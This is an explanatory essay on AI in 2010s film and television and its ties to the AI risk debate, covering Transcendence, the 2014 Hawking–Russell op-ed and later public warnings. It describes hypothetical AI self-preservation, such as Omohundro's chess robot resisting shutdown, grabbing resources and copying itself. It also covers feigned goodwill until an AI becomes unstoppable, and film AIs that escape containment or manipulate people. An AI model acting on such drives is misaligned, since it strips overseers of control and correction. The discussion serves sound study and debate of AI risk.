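# AI in film and television of the 2010s and its ties to the debate about AI risk

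## The AI risk debate and screen AI before 2014

Artificial intelligence (AI) was a frequent subject of film and television between 2011 and 2020. Films such as *Transcendence*, *Ex Machina* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and series such as *Person of Interest*, *Westworld* and *Black Mirror* told stories about machines that match or outdo people. A few philosophers and independent researchers had been debating the dangers of such machines, largely among themselves. Newspapers began covering the debate in 2014 and 2015, when well-known scientists and entrepreneurs issued public warnings, one of them timed to the release of *Transcendence*.

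Screenwriters and researchers drew on many of the same ideas. Some screenwriters had read the researchers' work or taken their advice, while other scripts merely resemble the research. Telling these cases apart takes some familiarity with the ideas, most of which were in print by 2010.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. A pocket calculator does sums better than any accountant but can't do the rest of the accountant's job. A superintelligence would do the whole job better, and would also outperform doctors and novelists at theirs. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) required the machine to be at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

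The statistician I. J. Good argued that machines might quickly become far more intelligent than people. A machine that was better than the cleverest person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine than any human engineer could, and its successor could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

Good's tone was hopeful. He opens the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He puts his warning in a subordinate clause, writing that the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Chalmers quotes the passage without the proviso, but the neuroscientist Christof Koch includes it in his review of the debate for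 Scientific American, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*

Chalmers broke the argument into premises that critics could challenge one at a time: there will be human-level AI, soon after that AI beyond the human level, and soon after that superintelligence. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning that no war, ban or loss of interest stops the work. He also distinguished growth in intelligence from growth in speed, for which the researcher Ray Solomonoff had made a different argument in 1985. If designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into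 four years. Physics rules that out, and Chalmers claimed only that both speed and intelligence might go far beyond the human range in a fairly short time.

The disputed step is the one from AI that is better than humans to AI that soon becomes vastly better. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, collected three objections to it. The economist Robin Hanson held that "intelligence" means being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single thing to improve and no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that putting more effort into a technology makes it advance much faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suspected that growing complexity might limit intelligence, and that human brains have already met this limit. None of these objections shows that an intelligence explosion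 is impossible. Hanson's applies most directly to film and television, where a lone inventor or a single laboratory tends to make the breakthrough.

### Goals that go wrong

The AI risk debate is about what a very capable machine would do with its intelligence, which is harmless by itself. The simplest way for things to go badly is a misspecified goal, an instruction or objective that leaves out something its author cared about, so that fulfilling it does harm. Such goals are common in workplaces. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, they will keep calls short and hang up on some customers.

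The examples in the AI literature involve the same mistake with far more powerful machines. Koch repeats two from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In one, a machine whose goal is to make people happy implants electrodes in their pleasure centres. In the other, a machine whose goal is to make paper clips turns the whole planet into factories for them. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Brundage compares such a machine to a genie, which grants a wish as spoken.

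A machine clever enough to do all this would probably see that nobody wanted it, but understanding what people want is separate from acting on it. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage's example is an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. That would be very odd in a human, but it involves no contradiction in a designed machine, because its goals come from its designers.

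Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers or users want. Anyone who has hired a builder knows the difference between skill and alignment: a skilled builder can still put up, quickly and very well, a house that the owner never had in mind. Around 2010 the word was not yet standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation in San Francisco that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke of "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued against bolting a conscience onto a machine that would prefer to do something else. They wanted the preferences right from the start, and they expected good preferences to last. Gandhi, offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, would refuse to take it, and an AI that understood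 the effect of rewriting its own code would likewise keep the goals it had. (The reasoning protects bad goals just as well.)

They also doubted that anyone could write down the right goals, because human values change and are too complicated to identify by introspection. An AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might today be fighting to restore slavery. They tentatively proposed a machine that learns human values by watching people and asking them questions. This is value learning, in which an AI acquires values from examples, teaching or observed behaviour instead of written rules.

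### Omohundro's chess robot

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any other aim. A person who may travel, study or open a shop next year has a reason to save money this year, whichever they choose. In *The basic AI drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that machines would develop such goals without being programmed to, and that an AI with a harmless purpose could therefore be dangerous.

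The standard example comes from a lecture in Memphis in March 2008, which Omohundro (2009) published as *AGI-08 Talk*. It describes a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, whether engineers built it from neural networks or theorem provers. The robot will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. It will try to get more computers and energy to improve its play, and its goal gives it no reason not to take them from somebody else. It will also try to copy itself, because copies would play more chess, and to improve its algorithms, because better ones would improve every future game. It will protect its current goal, because a new one would mean less chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced each of these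 arguments to a single "if… then" and reported that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic.

Omohundro's argument rests on an idea from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off, and rivals can exploit such preferences. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to remove all such weaknesses in advance. Omohundro argued that, in the limit, it will behave like the rational agent of economic theory, which has one consistent measure of how good each outcome is and picks actions to maximise it. He allowed for unusual exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

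According to Omohundro, people stood up red-faced at lectures to shout that economics does not describe intelligence. Others called the argument anthropomorphic, though it does not require the chess robot to fear death or feel resentment. A better objection is that a real chess program searches only board positions, none of which includes an engineer about to unplug it. Omohundro's conclusion applies to a system that plans in the wider world and can represent its own off switch there. In 2008 nobody had such a system or knew how to build one. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that a system like this might imitate goodwill until it was too powerful for anyone to stop.

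### Capability control and motivation selection

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered these arguments and sorted the proposed safety measures into two groups. Capability control limits an AI's abilities, information, memory or access. Motivation selection shapes which outcomes the AI's choices favour.

Motivation selection comes in four kinds, and the blogger John Danaher discussed their weaknesses in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). *Direct specification* means writing the right rules or goals into the machine. The best-known attempt is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. People come to harm all the time, so a powerful robot that followed this law literally might put everyone into an artificial coma. *Domesticity* means giving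 the AI modest aims within a narrow setting, such as answering questions correctly. Even that aim could give the AI reason to acquire enormous resources to be sure of its answers. With *indirect normativity*, the designers give the AI a procedure for working out what people would want if they thought about it carefully and at length, and a small error in the procedure could be disastrous. *Augmentation* starts from a mind whose motives are already decent, probably a human one, and makes it more intelligent. Danaher pointed out that the result might be wonderful or terrible depending on whose mind was used, and gave Florence Nightingale and Hitler as contrasting examples.

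Omohundro's lecture gives the main argument against relying on barriers, which is that a machine with a reason to get past one will treat it as another problem to solve. This applies only to machines clever enough to solve it, so barriers may work well on weaker systems but fail on the ones that worried Bostrom most. Barriers can also be combined with shaping an AI's motivation. *Superintelligence 14*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests an AI that is kept in a sealed environment and has no desire to leave.

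### Who held these views, and why most of the field did not

Few people argued this way around 2010, and very few of them were AI researchers. Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The Singularity Institute held annual summits, and an invitation to the 2009 summit prompted Chalmers to write on the subject. Douglas Hofstadter had organised symposia at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Chalmers observed that the discussion otherwise took place in internet forums, popular books and workshops outside the universities. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that their institute was too small to do the research they were calling for. People who took the argument seriously disagreed about how soon such machines would arrive. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and the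 inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers was more cautious. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040 but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers, who met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. They traced the public's fears partly to "popular novels and movies", and some panellists took a forthcoming film, *The Singularity Is Near*, as a sign of the urgency that non-experts felt. The group proposed telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, but also favoured more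 research on checking how complex systems behave, to minimise surprises.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, explained the neglect differently in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, a few weeks before he signed the op-ed about *Transcendence*. According to *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (GiveWell, 2014), the subject had for years belonged to science fiction and to a fringe that usually lacked technical credentials. Researchers had invested their careers in the benefits of AI and sometimes took talk of danger as an attack on the field. Working on remote risks also took time away from current projects. Russell thought the biggest obstacle was that nobody had a technical framework for working on the problem. These reasons explain the neglect but don't settle whether the panel was right. Russell remembered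 the panel's main conclusion as being that the technology was too far off to matter yet, which is milder than what the chairs wrote, because they had doubted the outcomes themselves.

Bart Selman, one of those chairs, recalled in the undated slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist, but that about five years later a good fraction of researchers felt differently. Selman attributed the change mainly to technical progress, as machines were starting to see and hear after fifty years, and did not list cinema among the causes.

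Before 2014, film mostly made AI risk harder to take seriously. Sceptics attributed the public's worry to films, and people who shared the worry distanced themselves from films too. Yudkowsky and colleagues said they were interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling" and dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction. Bostrom gave Asimov about half a page, though the science writer Brian Clegg thought fiction deserved a chapter. Even so, Amnon Eden (2016) complained in *The Singularity Controversy* that critics of the risk argument were still attacking the plots of films.

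### The machines that screenwriters inherited

Writers in the 2010s inherited three stock figures. The mutinous computer controls a ship or an arsenal and turns on its operators, as HAL 9000 does in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and the American defence computer does in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). The robot uprising goes back to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) and reached its largest audiences with *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). The android who wants to be human is a gentler figure, found in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (from 1987), with Data, and in *Bicentennial Man* (1999). The older films were sometimes closer to the risk debate than its participants cared to admit. HAL kills most of the crew because their readiness to shut it down looks like a threat to the mission, which is the chess robot's reasoning forty years early, and Colossus carries out its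 instruction to prevent war by taking over the world. Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, according to *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, an article from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Good had also remarked, in the passage on the intelligence explosion reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. But people mostly remembered the uprising, with its hateful machines, and Eden blamed that image for much of the confusion over what the researchers were claiming.

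The main screen works of 2011 to 2020 that took up these figures and ideas, by year of first general release or broadcast, were:

| Year | Title | Form | Director or creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | *Person of Interest* | Series, to 2016 | Jonathan Nolan |
| 2011 | *Black Mirror* | Series, continuing after 2020 | Charlie Brooker |
| 2013 | *Her* | Film | Spike Jonze |
| 2013 | *Rick and Morty* | Animated series, continuing after 2020 | Justin Roiland, Dan Harmon |
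| 2014 | *Silicon Valley* | Series, to 2019 | Mike Judge, John Altschuler, Dave Krinsky |
| 2014 | *Transcendence* | Film | Wally Pfister |
| 2014 | *Automata* | Film | Gabe Ibáñez |
| 2014 | *Interstellar* | Film | Christopher Nolan |
| 2014 | *Big Hero 6* | Animated film | Don Hall, Chris Williams |
| 2015 | *Ex Machina* | Film | Alex Garland |
| 2015 | *Chappie* | Film | Neill Blomkamp |
| 2015 | *Avengers: Age of Ultron* | Film | Joss Whedon |
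| 2016 | *Westworld* | Series, to 2022 | Jonathan Nolan, Lisa Joy |
| 2018 | *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Documentary | Chris Paine |
| 2018 | *Upgrade* | Film | Leigh Whannell |
| 2019 | *I Am Mother* | Film | Grant Sputore |

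## Transcendence and the scientists' op-ed of 2014

Wally Pfister, who had been Christopher Nolan's cinematographer, made his debut as a director with *Transcendence*, which opened in American cinemas on 18 April 2014 and lost a great deal of money. The day after it opened, three physicists and the AI professor Stuart Russell used the film in a Huffington Post article to argue that people should take superintelligence seriously. Russell later said that his public commitment on the subject began with the article.

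### The plot

Will Caster (Johnny Depp) is an AI researcher who predicts a technological singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, and calls it "transcendence". An anti-technology group attacks several AI laboratories, and one member shoots Will with a polonium-laced bullet, which leaves him about a month to live. His wife Evelyn (Rebecca Hall), also a scientist, uploads his mind into the project's quantum computer. After Will's body dies, the program, speaking as Will, asks to be connected to the internet. Their friend Max Waters (Paul Bettany) doubts that it is Will and wants it shut down. Evelyn sends Max away and connects the program by satellite just before the group arrives to smash the equipment.

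After that nobody can contain the uploaded Will. Over two years he and Evelyn build an underground research centre in Brightwood, a remote desert town, and make rapid advances in medicine, energy and nanotechnology. Will's microscopic machines heal the sick, including a blind man, but also let him control the people they heal. Max, the FBI, the anti-technology group and the Casters' old mentor Joseph Tagger (Morgan Freeman) prepare a computer virus that will delete Will and, as a side effect, bring down technological civilisation. Evelyn, who has grown frightened, agrees to carry the virus in her body and let Will upload her.

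Will, who has printed himself a new human body, sees at once that Evelyn is carrying the virus. Then the attackers shell the site, fatally wounding her and destroying much of the power supply. Will has only enough power left to either heal her or upload the virus, and the group's leader is threatening to kill Max. Evelyn asks Will to save Max. He uploads the virus, he and Evelyn die, and the world's networks and electricity fail. Three years later, in the Casters' garden in Berkeley, Max watches a drop of water clean a puddle of oil. A Faraday cage, a metal mesh that blocks electromagnetic signals, has kept some of Will's tiny machines working.

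### Was Will Caster dangerous?

Wally Pfister, the director of *Transcendence*, did not see Will as a villain. In CinemaBlend's *Transcendence Director Explains The Twist Ending*, he said that he wanted audiences to be unsure which side to take, but also that everything Will does is for Evelyn, who hoped to repair a damaged planet. Michel Maharbiz, one of the film's scientific advisers, agreed in Sloan Science and Film's article *Transcendence* that "in the end the machine wasn't so bad". In *Johnny Depp's Worst Sci-Fi Movie*, a retrospective ten years after the release, Ryan Britt instead described Will as "a bargain-basement Bond villain" with a hideaway in the desert.

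Will's motives matter less than this disagreement suggests, because he would be dangerous even if he were kind. He can take over the mind of anyone he heals, so their safety depends on his staying kind. His machines are also spreading through the wind and water to people who never asked for treatment. He is remaking the world to suit one woman's wishes, which is close to a misspecified goal because it leaves out what everyone else might want. Max and the FBI cannot look inside him to check his goals, and a hostile machine would also have good reason to heal people while it needed allies. They are wrong about Will, but their fear is reasonable given what they know.

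The ending counts in Will's favour. Omohundro's chess robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, whereas Will knowingly takes in a virus that will delete him, because Evelyn asks him to spare a friend. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Transcendence* treats him as complicit in his own end because he saw the attack coming and could surely have found a way to survive it. He gives way because he began as a decent man, so the film is a fairly pure case of what Bostrom called augmentation. Pfister knew the weakness of that approach. He asked CinemaBlend what would happen if the uploaded mind belonged to the serial killer Ted Bundy, and Danaher makes the same point using Hitler as the example.

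The people who stop Will do the worst damage in the story. They sacrifice the internet and the power grid to delete him, and at the end they cannot be sure they needed to.

### Advisers, money and reviews

Pfister took the science more seriously than the reviews would suggest. He told Barta (2014), in *‘Dark Knight’ Cinematographer on Directing ‘Transcendence’, Artificial Intelligence*, that he had visited professors at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley in early 2012, and had hired two from Berkeley as consultants. The two, electrical engineer Maharbiz and neuroscientist Jose Carmena, edited the script line by line and then spent ten hours in Los Angeles going through it again with Pfister and his designers. Carmena told Sloan Science and Film that a realistic upload would have meant opening Will's skull, which a PG-13 film could not show, so they devised a procedure that only looked invasive. Maharbiz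 said that the nanotechnology broke "tons of laws of thermodynamics", and was amused that a vast mind could escape to a satellite in thirty-two seconds when he couldn't download a YouTube clip that fast.

Both men were experts on brains and devices, and neither was well known in the debate about AI risk. When asked whether a singularity would be good or bad, Carmena replied that nobody knew enough to tell and that he didn't worry about it. Pfister told Barta that the film was not strictly about AI, since the mind in the machine is human. The script shares the idea of runaway self-improvement with Good and Vinge, but the advice on record was about electrodes and nanoparticles. Elon Musk, who took part in the later debate, appears as himself in the audience at Will's lecture.

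The film cost between $100 million and $150 million and took $103 million worldwide, only $23 million of it in North America. It came fourth on its opening weekend, and estimates of the loss ranged from about $35 million to $100 million. On the review site Rotten Tomatoes, 19 per cent of 228 critics liked it. The Austin Chronicle (2014) called it a bright idea that the filmmakers had dulled, and the reviewer for the BFI (2014) complained of people staring at screens and "spouting bogus dialogue". Nikola Danaylov, who runs a website for singularity enthusiasts, wrote in *Transcendence* (2014) of being pleasantly surprised that nobody had made the film to frighten people for easy money. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that audiences used to clear heroes and villains disliked not knowing what to think of Will. That may be part of the reason the film did badly, though many critics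 who disliked it complained about the script.

### One article, two openings

Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell called their article *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). Hawking was the most famous physicist alive, Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize, and Tegmark was a cosmologist at MIT. Only Russell worked on AI. The Independent ran a lightly edited version on 1 May under the headline *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

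The Huffington Post version, published in April, begins "As the Hollywood blockbuster Transcendence debuts this weekend", while The Independent's, published in May, describes the film as "playing in cinemas". Both then mention Depp and Freeman and their clashing visions of the future, and warn readers against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. The Huffington Post version calls doing so "potentially our worst mistake ever", and The Independent's calls it "our worst mistake in history". In the closing comparison, the aliens send a "text message" in the Huffington Post and a "message" in The Independent. The Huffington Post text, which a blogger reposted in full as *Beware of Super Machines* (2014), also includes an appeal to "scientists, industrialists and generals" that The Independent's lacks. The Independent's headline made a bigger difference than these changes in wording.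 It attributed the whole article to Hawking, as a quotation about what *Transcendence* "looks at", and those words appear nowhere in the article.

Russell later described the piece as a review of the film, but only two of its sentences mention the film and neither judges it. Most of the argument was older. In Edge's *Life As We Know It*, Tegmark had already written that no physical law stops particles from computing better than brains do, and that whoever controlled such a technology would outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers and manipulate leaders. He also proposed spending 1 per cent of GDP on studying the singularity if there is even a 1 per cent chance of one within a lifetime, a proposal that the four left out in 2014. Russell's contribution came from a lecture of November 2013. The film was the news peg, the current event that gives an article its occasion.

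### The argument and its weak points

The four began from physics. Brains are arrangements of particles, and no known law rules out other arrangements that compute better. This is the safest step in their argument, and even the programmer Maciej Cegłowski accepted it in his scornful talk, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He observed that evolution never produced anything as fast as a motorcycle, but it produced people, who built one. The step establishes little, however, because physics permits any number of machines that nobody knows how to make, and we can't tell from physics whether the best possible mind might be twice as clever as a person or sixty thousand times. Tegmark's essay separated the question of whether superhuman AI is possible from the question of when it might arrive. A few researchers have denied even the possibility, though it would be a strange coincidence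 if evolution had stopped exactly at the limit. Stanford's AI100 report, quoted in *Human compatible book review*, held that superhuman robots were, "unlike in the movies", probably not even possible. Russell answered that he had never before seen serious AI researchers say so in public.

The four scientists called Good's intelligence explosion possible but did not say it was likely. Russell went further on the radio, saying there would be "no limit" to how smart such a machine could become, which is more than Good's argument can support. Cegłowski replied that he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he is the best neurosurgeon who ever lived. He argued that the neural networks of 2016 were as tangled as a brain, and that engineers improved them mainly by feeding them more data. This is a good objection to a machine that tinkers with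 its own parts, but a weaker one to the machine Good described, which does an AI engineer's job and designs a successor from scratch. Katja Grace's doubt, that extra effort may not speed up a technology very much, is a stronger objection here because it applies to successors too.

The four imagined an intelligence explosion producing technology capable of "outsmarting financial markets" and "out-manipulating human leaders", but they didn't explain how. Cegłowski jokes that Hawking may be one of the most brilliant people alive, but he can't talk his cat into its carrier if it doesn't want to go. The joke makes a fair point that being much cleverer than another creature doesn't bring power over it, and a machine on a server would have only talk to work with. But markets and governments run on messages, and people, unlike cats, can be talked into things, as when Will Caster gets out of his laboratory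 by asking his wife.

The article's central claim is about control, but the four scientists hardly argued for it. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". Pfister drew the opposite moral from his own film, telling CinemaBlend that technology does good or bad "depending on whose hands it's in". The four thought this was true only of the near future. Omohundro's earlier example of the chess robot gives the reasons their article lacks. Cegłowski doubted that a clever mind would pursue any goal so single-mindedly, and gave the example of the cleverest person he ever met, a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft. Even if he is right, a machine with many shifting motives would not necessarily be obedient. Another of his objections supports the scientists' concern about control. He asked how people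 who cannot build a secure webcam will write a flawless set of values for a superintelligence at the first attempt.

Finally, they complained that hardly anyone was studying the problem outside four non-profit institutes and a few others like them. Neither version of the op-ed disclosed the scientists' own ties to these institutes. Moss (2014), in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, listed Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisers to one of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Tegmark was then setting up another, the Future of Life Institute. That doesn't make the complaint untrue, and Russell had told GiveWell much the same in February. The serious objection is that the work was premature. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quoted a leading researcher who worried about dangerous AI no more than about overpopulation on Mars. The strength of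 this objection depends on how long the preparations would take and how much time is left, which the scientists addressed with a comparison.

### The message from the aliens

The op-ed compared the arrival of AI to that of a superior alien civilisation that had written to say it would come in a few decades. People would not answer "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", the four wrote, but that is more or less how they are treating AI. Russell had tried the idea out in November 2013 on an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, according to his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including universal death, eternal life and a visit from aliens, and argued that another, superintelligent AI, would be the biggest. TIME's *Stuart Russell* opens with a later version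 of the analogy, in which humanity replies to the aliens' email with an out-of-office notice.

The op-ed's comparison of AI to approaching aliens is a good answer to the excuse that a danger thirty years away can wait, because nobody would say that about the aliens. But the aliens have told us when they will arrive. Sceptics dispute whether and when superintelligence will arrive, so the comparison assumes the point in dispute. Someone who expects superintelligence in 300 years, or never, can agree about the aliens without changing their mind about AI.

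People also build AI, whereas aliens would simply arrive. Russell himself said at Dulwich that AI is something "over which we have some say". The builders can slow down or choose their machine's goals, so their position is less desperate than waiting for an alien fleet, but they also have less excuse for not thinking about it. Tegmark had earlier used a gentler comparison, with parents whose child is cleverer than they are and who may be raising either a source of pride or a highly intelligent murderer. This comparison suits the problem better, since parents have some influence on how the child turns out, but it is less likely to get people's attention.

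### Russell and Koch on the radio

On 9 May, Russell and the neuroscientist Christof Koch discussed the film for nearly 27 minutes on the American radio programme Science Friday, in *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014). Neither found the upload believable. According to the account published by The World, Koch said that nobody knew how detailed a copy of a brain would have to be. The memory of a first kiss lies in the synapses, the contact points between nerve cells, and there are about a quadrillion of them. Scientists could not yet accurately simulate a worm with 302 nerve cells. Russell noted that the scientists in the film upload a brain with perhaps twenty-five electrodes and a little drilling.

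Koch and Russell both believed AI could be dangerous. Koch thought it might prove to be humanity's final invention within fifty to a hundred years. Russell compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists who discovered the chain reaction and then realised that an uncontrolled one is a bomb. He said AI would need to be controlled too. He added that senior colleagues who had never expressed concern in public were telling him privately that the field should take the danger seriously. This cannot be verified, but it suggests that the scepticism of the 2009 Asilomar panel was fading.

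Much of the conversation was about whether Will is conscious, which matters to the plot but has little bearing on AI risk. Russell said that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would give it back because nobody knows how to build one. He worried about machines too intelligent to predict or control, whether or not they were conscious.

### The second row in Boston

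Russell describes his experience with the film near the start of *Human Compatible*. In April 2014 he was at a conference in Iceland when National Public Radio called to ask for an interview about *Transcendence*. He had read the reviews but hadn't seen the film, because he was living in Paris, where it would not open until June. He was stopping in Boston on his way home for a meeting connected with the Defense Department, so he took a taxi from the airport to the nearest cinema. He shrank in his seat as he watched activists who feared superintelligent AI shoot an AI professor from Berkeley. Russell put the character's resemblance to him down to coincidence, though it may have been slightly less of one than it seemed, since Pfister had found his consultants at Berkeley.

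Russell writes that once the article appeared on 19 April, he was "publicly committed" to the view that his own field might endanger his own species. By his own account he had reached that view by 2013, and he gave the Dulwich lecture five months before *Transcendence* was released. The film therefore did not bring him to the view, but it gave people a reason to ask him about it. The article came out one day after the film, so he may not have seen it by then.

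### Who noticed

The Atlantic remarked that few readers cared. The trade magazine Electronic Design did cover the British version, in *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, whose writer admitted not having seen *Transcendence*. Some people who already followed the subject found Russell's name more striking than Hawking's, because AI was Russell's own field. Later that year, Hawking and Musk gave much more prominent warnings, independently of the film.

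The Future of Life Institute held its official launch at MIT on 24 May, five weeks after the article, with the actor Alan Alda as moderator and Wilczek on the panel, as Tegmark recorded in *FLI launch event @ MIT* (2014). Morgan Freeman, who in the film helps to destroy the machine, joined the institute's scientific advisory board. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) lists him there in January 2015, beside Hawking and Musk. The Register also noted that he had not signed the open letter on AI that the institute published that month, and its sub-editor wondered whose side he was on. Freeman probably joined in 2014, because people online were asking how the institute had recruited him not long after it introduced itself, but the institute's page *Morgan Freeman* gives no date. Nothing on record connects his joining with his role in the film.

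## Films as occasions for news stories about AI risk, 2014 to 2016

The four scientists who wrote about *Transcendence* chose their own news peg, but over the next two years journalists usually chose it. AI risk was hard to report without a peg, because a danger that may be decades away gives a newspaper no reason to run a story on a particular day. A film has an opening date, a cast giving interviews and free photographs. A reporter who wants to write more than a review also needs something from the real world, such as a sentence from Stephen Hawking about the end of the human race. Stories about such warnings need pictures, and films supply them because nobody can photograph a superintelligence.

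### The warnings in order

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014. On the first weekend of August, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter. He wrote "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes", and hoped that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main software.) Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reprinted both messages, although neither mentions the robots in the headline. Pasick also noted that people sometimes compare Musk to the comic-book hero Tony Stark, who builds a murderous AI in *Age of Ultron*, released nine months later.

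On 24 October 2014, Musk told an audience at MIT that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat". Kedmey (2014) took its headline, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, from the same remarks. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk*, Musk also said that HAL 9000, the killer computer in *2001*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with the AI he had in mind.

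On 2 December a BBC interviewer asked Hawking about the new software that helped him speak by suggesting the next word. Hawking replied that primitive AI had been very useful but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also reports his reasoning, a brief version of Good's intelligence explosion, that the machine would redesign itself faster and faster and that people, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete. In the reported remarks Hawking did not discuss what goals the machine would have. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who thought nobody could know whether such a machine would help people, ignore them or destroy them, but was betting that it would help.

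The open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 11 January 2015 was much milder. Its signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter, reproduced in the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), never mentions extinction or superintelligence, which probably made it easier to sign. Over 70 researchers signed at the start, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and more than 8,000 people eventually signed. The signatories included the founders of the AI company DeepMind, both chairs of the sceptical 2009 Asilomar panel, and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics who had advised the makers of *Ex Machina*. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) listed thirteen outlets as a sample of the coverage.

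Four days later Musk gave the institute $10 million. In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he explained that leading AI researchers were saying safety mattered and "I agree with them". Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for fields such as economics and law (CSER, 2015). The headlines were more dramatic, with the Christian Science Monitor running *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* and Engadget describing Musk as keeping AI "from going full Skynet", a reference to the computer that starts the war in the *Terminator* films. When the institute later chose 37 projects to fund, including a $136,000 study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control, the Oxford Martin School's report was titled *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

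At the end of January, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, how much of a threat superintelligence would be. Gates expected machines to do many jobs before they became superintelligent, and thought that would be good if people managed it well. He expected machines to be intelligent enough "to be a concern" "a few decades after that". The BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* contrasted this with the view of Eric Horvitz, the head of Microsoft's research lab, who did not think people would lose control of AI. Horvitz had signed the open letter a fortnight earlier, so he and Gates disagreed more about how worried to be than about what to do.

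A book, a question about speech software and a question on Reddit prompted the best-known of these warnings. None was prompted by a new film, though Musk mentioned an old one. News outlets brought in new films when they reported the warnings. The BBC illustrated its story about Gates with stills from *Ex Machina*, *Age of Ultron* and *Chappie*, two of which had not yet opened, and TechRadar's *Scared of robots* cited *Ex Machina* to show that the subject was current.

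### The film and the warning side by side

In *Ex Machina*, a robot called Ava manipulates a young programmer into helping her escape. The film opened in Britain on 21 January 2015, ten days after the open letter. Its director, Alex Garland, "couldn't have picked a better time", according to Stuff's article "Ex Machina". *Age of Ultron*, in which Tony Stark's peacekeeping program decides to exterminate humanity, followed in the spring.

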